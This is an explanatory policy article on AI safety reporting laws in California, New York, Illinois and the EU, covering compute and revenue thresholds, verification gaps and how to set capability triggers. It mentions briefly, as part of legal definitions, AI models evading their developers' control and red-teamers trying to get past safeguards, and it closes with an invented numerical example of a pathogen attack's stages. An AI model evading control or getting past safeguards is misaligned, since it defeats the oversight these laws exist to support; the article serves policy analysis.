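# Mandatory AI safety reporting: how thresholds and test standards would be set

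## What reporting laws require and what they leave undecided

Mandatory AI safety reporting requires developers of the most capable AI models to disclose how they test those models for dangerous abilities, what the tests find, and any serious incidents that follow. Most of this evidence exists only inside the companies, so a legislature has few ways to learn whether a new model could help someone build a pathogen other than requiring the developer to report it. California's reporting law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union has applied its own rules to general-purpose models since August 2025. Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

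These laws specify who must produce a document and roughly which topics it must cover, but they specify much less about what would make the document good.

### One model's path through California's law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue plans to use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model that can write, code and answer scientific questions. That amount of computation makes the model a frontier model under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025). Because the company's revenue is above $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and the law's heavier duties apply.

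The first document SB 53 requires is a frontier AI framework, a public account of how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to decide that a model has become dangerous, the safeguards it applies once a model crosses them, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased model weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The company must follow its framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

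Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form does not count, nor does harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total.

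SB 53 does not require safety evaluations or red-team tests by name. A safety evaluation measures what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. For example, testers might give it two hundred laboratory troubleshooting problems and compare its score with that of trained virologists. In a red-team test, people or other AI systems act as attackers. They try to get past the model's safeguards or make it misbehave, and record which attempts succeeded and how much effort they took. A developer would normally want both kinds of test, because a score on virology problems is weak evidence of how easily a determined user could get past the model's refusals.

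Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers can include all of this in the system card, the longer technical document they already publish with new models. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted text for five years.

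The company posts this report on its website and can release the model the same day. It doesn't have to send the report to anyone in government. It does send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, by default every three months. It also reports any critical safety incident to the office, normally within 15 days. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office must review the incident reports that developers send, and it may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, it also publishes an anonymized, aggregated account of them each year.

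The public can read a summary of test results, but no agency has a duty to check it. Incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the agency, and the public cannot request them. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and would probably learn of one from the press, the published documents, or an employee. SB 53 protects employees who work on incident risk from retaliation if they come forward.

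### The federal attempt and what replaced it

The first American reporting requirement came from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defense. Companies training foundation models (large general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks) had to share their safety test results with federal agencies if the models might pose risks to national security or public health, as Roll Call reported in *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023).

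In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control arm, proposed reporting procedures for such an order in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Covered companies would have filed quarterly reports and answered the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. FedScoop reported that the subjects were development activity, cybersecurity and red-team results. SB 53, by contrast, gives California's emergency office no express power to ask companies questions.

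The rule was still a proposal on January 20, 2025, when President Trump rescinded the order it was based on. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a later order that created a category of covered frontier models for voluntary national security review but did not require licensing.

California had already considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance, update the list of covered models and set auditing standards, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a working group, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" SB 53 was an attempt to put those principles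 into law.

### The laws side by side

New York ended up with nearly the same requirements. Governor Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it, and signed the rewrite on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The operative text is now the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European row below is based on Articles 51 to 55 and 101 of the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024.

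| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | Framework; transparency report for each new or substantially modified model; internal-use risk summaries; critical safety incidents | Framework and transparency report: the public, on the company's website. The rest: Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
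| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 1, 2027) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same, plus a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts every two years | Framework and transparency report: the public. The rest: a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
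| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028) | Frontier developers; most duties fall on large ones | The same as California, plus a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly outside audit | Framework, transparency report and redacted audit: the public. The rest: the state emergency management agency. Incidents and redacted audits also go to the attorney general | The same as New York |
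| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, including test results; a summary of training data. With systemic risk: notification, evaluations with adversarial testing, serious incidents | Documentation: the European Commission's AI Office on request, and in part companies building on the model. Training summary: the public. Notifications: the Commission. Incidents: the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

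The three state laws share most of their wording, including the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. All three require a smaller frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties for breaking those duties apply only to large frontier developers. For a developer that barely counts as large, with annual revenue just over $500 million, California's maximum penalty per violation is about 0.2 percent of that revenue.

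The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's technical documentation, including test results, while California officials read the same transparency report that the company publishes on its website for everyone. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, finds a rough consensus forming across these regimes but continued disagreement on definitions and scope, the sort of detail that has held up legislation before.

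### Three owners for every open question

Legislators who write AI safety reporting laws settle some questions in the statute, leave some to an agency, and leave the rest to the company that files the report.

The statutes specify what can be stated as a number or a list: how much computing power brings a model under the law, how many deaths make a catastrophe, which documents must exist, how soon an incident report is due, and how large a fine can be. Even these provisions use some vague terms. SB 53 repeatedly depends on whether something is "material", "reasonable" or "substantially modified", and if the attorney general sues, a judge will have to decide what those terms mean.

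California leaves fairly little to its agencies. The Office of Emergency Services designs the incident form, sorts the reports it receives and decides what to pass on. It can also accept a federal incident-reporting regime in place of the state's, if a suitable one is created. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature. New York gives its office broader powers. The office may write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement that developers send it their frameworks. It is much less clear whether a power to demand more information would allow the office to set a passing mark for a safety test.

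The developer decides everything else, including most of what determines whether a report is worth reading. It chooses which dangerous abilities to look for, where to set the capability thresholds, which tests to run, how hard to push the model during testing, and when a modified version counts as new enough to need a report. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could cover the topic of outside evaluators by stating that it uses none.

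Small differences in wording can change who decides how often developers report. All three states require internal-use summaries every three months by default and allow a different schedule. In California, the developer chooses the alternative and notifies the agency in writing, so it could try to report only once a year. The only limit is that the schedule be "reasonable". In New York, the developer has to request a different schedule and the office has to agree.

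### Are the gaps a good idea?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, gives the fullest defense of leaving so much open. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a policy that does not work, and a late one may leave society exposed to a serious risk. SB 53 addresses this dilemma by making the rule itself produce evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law lets them design their own risk management and has them disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators then know more when they write the next law.

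Test requirements written into a statute can become outdated quickly. In September 2025 the Assembly committee's analysis listed OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 as examples of modern frontier models. Their developers had superseded all four by the end of 2026. A statutory biology test that suited those models would quite possibly be unsuitable now, and amending the statute would take at least a legislative session.

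The weak joint is the second half of the slogan. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an approach that empowers government to verify industry's claims, which is a generous description of SB 53 as enacted. Neither the emergency office nor the Department of Technology gets a power to inspect a model, repeat a test or question a developer. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report half concedes the point: it calls SB 53 a first step and wants California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. (Its writers are also close to the subject.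 One, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic; another, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.)

Some of the gaps came from political opposition rather than scientific uncertainty. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers changed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns." They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030 and the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, and they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Uncertainty about AI is a poor reason to drop audits, though it might justify waiting to write a test standard.

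Another objection is that the laws give developers a reason to be vague. Under all three state laws, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking a framework it wrote itself. A promise to stop a release if a model scores above 60 percent on a named test gives the attorney general something to sue over, while a promise to "consider the results of appropriate evaluations" does not. An honest, specific developer therefore carries more legal risk than a vague one. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but its operative sections standardize only the list of topics. New York's version requires a framework to describe each topic "in detail", which should help a little. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would address the problem directly by having an outside verifier identify where a framework is too unclear to judge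 compliance against.

Governor Hochul's complaint about the first RAISE Act is usually cited on this side of the argument, but it fits less well than it appears to. Her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield (2025) quote in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, faulted the bill for imposing "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." The bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Transformer reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. Lawmakers could have met her objection by defining an unreasonable risk, but they deleted the prohibition instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments as addressing her concerns by aligning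 the act with California's. The amended act is more specific about which documents a developer must publish, but it sets no standard for how much risk is too much.

A vague ban exposes a company to penalties it cannot predict, while a vague disclosure duty mostly produces uninformative reports. The second problem is easier to tolerate for a while, which is probably the best argument for the path the states took. But that argument applies only to test methods and capability thresholds, where the science is still changing. A common reporting format or an agency's right to ask follow-up questions would not become outdated with the next model, and the Commerce Department had already drafted a duty to answer such questions in 2024.

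### The two errors

A threshold set by a legislator, agency or developer can miss a dangerous model or burden a harmless one. The California Legislature acknowledged both risks in the findings of SB 53. It aimed at "the very most advanced" systems to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation.

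Suppose developers release twelve models in a year, two of them dangerous. A low threshold that covers ten models, including both dangerous ones, leads to eight unnecessary reports. A high threshold that covers four models, including one dangerous one, leads to only three unnecessary reports but leaves the other dangerous model unreported. Moving the threshold between these two levels reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. To reduce both, officials need a measure that tracks danger more closely.

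How far to lean depends on the stakes, and a rough calculation shows what matters. Let *p* be the chance that a given model is dangerous enough to cause a disaster, *L* the loss if it does, *a* the chance that a report leads someone to prevent the loss, and *c* the cost of producing and reviewing the report. Requiring a report pays when

*p* × *a* × *L* > *c*.

This example sets *L* at $1 billion, the damage figure in the state laws, and assumes that a report costs $1 million in total. If a report has a one-in-ten chance of averting the disaster, the duty is worthwhile for any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If that chance is one in a thousand, because the report is empty or nobody competent reads it, the break-even point rises to 100 percent and the duty is never worth its cost. The calculation omits loss of life and the value of evidence for writing later laws,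 the benefit the Carnegie argument relies on most. Even so, it shows that an official needs a view on how good the reports will be and who will check them in order to choose a threshold sensibly.

The two errors also differ in who complains about them. A company that has to file a needless report knows it and can lobby against the rule, while people who might be harmed by a missed model don't know who they are. The late changes to SB 53 fit that pattern. Lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Each change reduces reporting but somewhat raises the chance of missing an important model or incident.

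## Choosing which developers and models must report

Most reporting laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts because it has to budget for the chips, and nobody has to run a test or agree on what the result means. Officials can therefore tell a developer months before the model exists that the law applies to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists these advantages and adds that data-center operators may be able to check a developer's estimate.

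The number of operations used to train a model is only an indirect measure of what the finished model can do, which is what the laws are meant to address.

### Counting the operations

For a large language model, a standard estimate of training compute is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations. Many current models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula counts only active parameters.

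Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

California's SB 53 classes a model as a frontier model if its training uses more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Suppose a company has trained a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations. If it then uses 5 × 10^24 more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. The company can count as a frontier developer before its total passes the threshold, because SB 53 applies that label once a company has started training and intends to use that much compute.

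A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company trains on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second (roughly an Nvidia H100), and uses 40 percent of that capacity on average. The chips perform 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reach 10^26 in about 58 days. The company that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, so it could catch a large understatement but not a small one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models accept either method and allow an error of 30 percent. With that much error, the estimate for the example model could fall on either side of California's threshold, and SB 53 doesn't specify an allowed margin of error.

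### What the count leaves unsettled

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If the company in the example used an older model of the same size to write 6 trillion of its training tokens, generating that text took about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) = 4.8 × 10^24 operations. The multiplier is 2 because the older model only produces text and its parameters aren't adjusted. Including those operations puts the model over 10^26 even without reinforcement learning. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include synthetic data generation in the count. SB 53 has no rule on it, so a California developer has a respectable argument for leaving it out.

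Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, is a harder case because the small model acquires much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the operations. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. If an hour on one of the chips above costs $2, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, so the clause reached models far below the main compute threshold.

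The New York State Senate's S. 8828 removed that clause when it repealed the article containing it and added a new article. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the final definition depends on whether a model's training used more than 10^26 operations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the state adopted California's definition of which models are covered. Neither law now covers a small distilled model, however capable the model it was distilled from.

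Merged models raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. A developer can average the parameters of two existing models with very little computation. If each took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the merged model exceeds California's threshold if the developer adds the two figures, but not if it counts only the larger. Adding them seems the better rule, with any shared training counted once, because otherwise a company could avoid the threshold by splitting one large run into two.

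Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This spares thousands of businesses that adapt models for uses such as customer service. For the example model, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 operations, about three times the amount at which the EU presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. Because a modest amount of training can be enough to strip out a model's safeguards, a company could do so without normally taking on a provider's duties.

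California's wording leaves a different gap because it defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use. If one company releases the example model at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 5 × 10^24, the model's total exceeds 10^26, but on the most natural reading neither company is a frontier developer.

An agency could settle most of these counting rules in a few pages of guidance. New York's office could probably do so under its power to write rules, but SB 53 doesn't assign that job to any California agency.

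SB 53 also doesn't assign anyone to check the figure. The company decides whether it has crossed the line, and if it decides that it hasn't, it files nothing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns about this, citing an earlier AI rule in New York that led to widespread "null compliance," in which companies posted nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were breaking the law or not covered by it. New York's new law partly remedies this. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the state's office must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a journalist or a rival can see if a well-known laboratory is missing and ask why.

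### 10^26 or 10^25

California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, a figure taken from the 2023 executive order. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure, which the government set by decree. The EU's threshold is a tenth of that, 10^25.

California uses 10^26 operations as a fixed cutoff, while the EU presumes that a model at or above 10^25 has systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a scientific panel can alert it to such models. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria the Commission may consider, including the size of the model and its training data, its benchmark results and its reach. Having 10,000 registered business users is enough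 for a model's reach to count as high impact.

The EU can therefore correct both kinds of error one model at a time. California officials could not apply SB 53 to a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations unless the Legislature changed the definition.

Few developers disclose how much compute they use, so outsiders have to estimate how many models each threshold covers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Even the higher threshold may soon cover far more systems than the handful legislators had in mind.

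Both lines also miss models that experts consider important. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the base model of its R1 system has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's line and a thirtieth of California's. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* named R1 among its examples of frontier models in early 2025, but the law that grew out of that report would not have covered it.

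### Does compute still track capability?

R1 is part of a general trend of developers reaching the same performance with less training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of how fast this happens. Epoch AI found that the compute required halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. At the threefold rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, and the 10^26 figure is already three years old.

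Small developers may not get the full benefit of that trend. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses improvements that help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. To the extent that progress comes from such improvements, estimates based on the largest models overstate how fast dangerous abilities reach cheap models.

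Better data also improves models without raising the operation count. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, which means efficiency a little less than doubled each year. The experiments stopped at 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, and Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models.

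A second problem is that none of the legal thresholds count the computing a model does when someone uses it, because that happens after training. A reasoning model writes out long chains of intermediate steps before it answers, and a user can often get a better answer by paying for more of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time such models arrived, although one of its four measures showed no change. It also notes that developers began using more reinforcement learning in the same few months. California's cumulative rule counts the reinforcement learning but not the extra computing at the time of use. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of the two, so it is hard to say how much of the gain comes from computing that the rule doesn't count.

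In November 2026, OpenAI published a new kind of evidence on how its models had improved: its record of their pretraining loss (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and before reinforcement learning.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then fitted a trend to the figures for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved abruptly.

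METR's plot is much weaker evidence about compute thresholds because it shows loss against release date, not against operations. The steeper fall could come from bigger training runs, better use of each operation, or both. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research while increasing the scale. A compute threshold would have registered the change if it came mostly from increased scale, since operation counts would have risen along with capability, but would have missed it if it came mostly from efficiency. OpenAI could show which explanation is right by publishing the number of operations behind each loss figure.

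The measurement may also be unreliable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's sample of unseen text was small and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, which may have affected the scores.

Pachocki wants developers to use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. A METR employee, in a personal comment that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, thought loss was a better guide than compute alone because so much recent progress comes from efficiency. But loss can miss large differences in capability. It does not depend on reinforcement learning at all, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability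 scores of 127 and 149. Loss also varies with each company's data and way of splitting text, so a state could not simply set one legal threshold for all developers. Loss would be more useful as a figure that developers disclose each year than as the test of who has to report.

### The $500 million revenue test

In California and New York, the revenue test decides which developers carry the heavier duties. It counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates for the previous calendar year. The practical argument for the test is that companies already keep audited accounts, and those above the threshold can afford a compliance team.

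*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised against general tests of company size. It argued that some major AI developers are small by conventional measures such as headcount, and that a size test can cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The first objection still applies to SB 53, but the second has little force because revenue matters only after a company has passed the compute threshold. A supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales has no duties unless it trains a frontier model.

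Suppose a new laboratory raises $5 billion from investors, sells nothing, and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations for its own research. Because it has no revenue, it does not count as a large frontier developer. It therefore doesn't have to write a framework or send summaries of its internal-use risks to the state, and it faces no civil penalty for failing to report an incident. It must provide a basic transparency report only if it makes the model available to others, which it may never do. Its staff do have whistleblower protection, and a report from them may be the state's best chance of learning about a problem. The laboratory could be running one of the most capable models in the world, but its revenue would give no sign of that.

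Timing causes a milder version of the same problem. A company whose revenue jumps from $200 million to $3 billion during 2027 does not count as a large developer until January 2028, and it could release several models before then.

An investor's revenue counts toward whether a laboratory is classed as large only if the investor controls the laboratory or the two are under common control. The revenue of a technology company that holds a large minority stake without control is therefore excluded, even if the company supplies most of the laboratory's money and all of its chips.

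Reporting rules are even harder to enforce against foreign developers that publish their model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 is not expressly limited to companies based in California and may apply beyond the state. New York's version applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A foreign company with enough revenue could therefore owe the full set of documents, but the attorney general would have to pursue a penalty of at most a few million dollars against a company that may have no office or assets in the country. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model, and the American companies that host it have no reporting duty because they did not train it. The EU requires foreign providers of systemic-risk models to appoint a representative inside the Union, which gives officials a local contact. American states could copy that rule fairly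 easily.

### Other ways to choose

A test based on research spending would cover a laboratory with no sales. New York's first RAISE Act used a similar test, defining a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton. New York later replaced it with the revenue test. Spending is a better sign than sales that a company is working at the frontier, and it changes less from one model to the next. But regulators would have to decide which spending counts. A cloud company's chips serve customers as well as researchers, and a company near the threshold could book salaries or data purchases under another heading. A spending test would also miss a developer that builds cheaply on other people's work.

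The number of users matters for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice given to millions of people. It is a poor measure of catastrophic risk, because one person with a pathogen is enough to cause a disaster and a model used only within the company has no public users. For open-weight models, even the developer may not know how many people use them.

| Measure | When the developer knows it | Who else could check it | Main gap |
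|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Data-center operators, roughly | Distilled models; computing at the time of use |
| Revenue | At the end of each year | Financial auditors | Laboratories without sales |
| Research spending | During the year | Financial auditors | Cheap models built on others' work |
| Number of users | After release | Few outsiders | Internal use; a single dangerous user |
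| Capability tests | After some or all of training | Anyone able to repeat the test | Abilities the testers fail to draw out |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concluded that compute should not be the only criterion and probably works best as an easy first filter for choosing which developers to examine more closely. Capability tests, which measure danger more directly, could then be used to determine which of them must file a full report. The working group had reservations about that second step because it was unclear which tests were reliable enough.

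In the earlier example of twelve models, a low threshold covered ten, including both dangerous ones. At $1 million each, ten full reports cost $10 million. A filter could reduce that cost. Suppose the ten developers each file a short notice, with the operation count and a few standard test scores, at $50,000 each, and the agency then asks for full reports on only the four most capable models. The total falls to $4.5 million, and the agency still gets full reports on both dangerous models if the scores rank them in the top four. If the scores are poor measures of capability, the agency may not request a full report on a dangerous model.

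A filter at 10^25 would still have missed R1, so any two-step system also needs a way to cover models below the filter, like the EU's power to designate a model. The best available design is probably a low compute threshold that requires only a short notice, with full duties for models that meet a capability test and a limited power to add others by name. The $500 million test could still be used to decide how much paperwork a company can bear, but it should not determine whether the company has to assess its internal risks.

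### Revising the line

California's agencies can only advise on which companies the law should apply to, although Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this among the choices the state makes at the start of implementation. The agencies advise through the Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions, which is first due by January 1, 2027.

SB 53 requires the department to consider similar thresholds elsewhere, align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes, and take advice from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The department must also prefer definitions that a company can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three of these criteria, which gives it an advantage before the department looks at any evidence. The list does not mention how well a measure predicts danger, though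 the department could raise this under its broader duty to reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

New York's office, for all its rulemaking power, probably could not replace 10^26 with another number, because the figure is in the statute.

The European Commission has the strongest formal power to change a threshold. It can amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. A California amendment must pass both houses and be signed by the governor, and the history of SB 53 suggests that companies would use the occasion to ask for other changes.

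The clearest sign that a threshold is out of date is a model below it that matches models above it on the same tests of dangerous capabilities. Another is a cluster of new models just under the threshold, which would suggest that companies are designing around it. A serious incident involving an uncovered model would also be strong evidence, but SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents with models below the frontier, so the state might not hear of one. An agency could also ask each covered developer how many operations it would now need to reproduce its own best model from a year earlier. If the typical answer is a third of the original number, a model built with a third of the threshold's operations could now match one that was at the threshold a year ago.

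These signs will sometimes support opposite changes to the threshold. As chips get cheaper, more models will pass 10^26 operations, and companies will ask the state to raise the threshold. As training gets more efficient, dangerous abilities will appear in smaller models, which is a reason to lower it. SB 53 directs the department to keep its definitions aimed at models "at the frontier", which favors raising it. But a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when a better one comes out. If the department follows that instruction literally, California could stop requiring reports on models that are as dangerous as the ones it covers today.

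## Setting the capability level that triggers a duty

An agency can use a compute filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, but someone must then judge how much dangerous capability should trigger a full report. That judgment involves three questions, which developers and legislators often treat as one.

A risk threshold is the amount of expected harm at which a government will act, such as 40 extra deaths a year. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a science graduate make a known pathogen. An indicator is a test score that stands in for the capability, such as 55 percent on a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. Voters and their representatives can reasonably argue about a risk threshold, but writing a capability threshold requires knowledge of how attacks happen, and choosing an indicator requires expertise in test design.

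American legislators have so far avoided putting a number on acceptable risk. SB 53 sets a minimum size for a catastrophe, but the risk of one only has to be "foreseeable and material". The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would leave licensed verifiers to decide what is acceptable. They would judge whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office.

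### From a harm to a test score

An official can turn a risk threshold into an indicator in five steps: choosing a harm, describing how it would come about, finding the stage where a model's help matters most, choosing a test for that stage, and setting a cut-off with a safety margin. The example below and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that 200 groups a year try to make and release a known pathogen. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people. The expected harm is

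200 × (1 / 10,000) × 1,000 = 20 deaths a year.

If a model makes every attempt five times as likely to succeed, expected deaths rise to 100 a year, so the model adds 80.

On these averages, an attempt succeeds about once in 50 years without the model and about once in 10 years with it. Even with the model, there is a 61 percent chance of no success in five years. An agency that had badly underestimated the model would therefore probably see nothing wrong for years, so it can't set a loose threshold and rely on events to correct the error.

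The second step is to break an attempt into stages. Say a group has a 1 in 2 chance of making a workable plan, 1 in 10 of getting the starting material, 1 in 50 of growing it, 1 in 5 of preparing it for release and 1 in 2 of releasing it. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 10,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would only double the overall chance. A model that raised success at the growing stage from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 would multiply it by five. In this example, then, testers should look hardest at help with growing the material, and a model that writes alarming plans matters less than it seems to. (The multiplication assumes that a group can't switch to an easier route, which real groups would try to do.)

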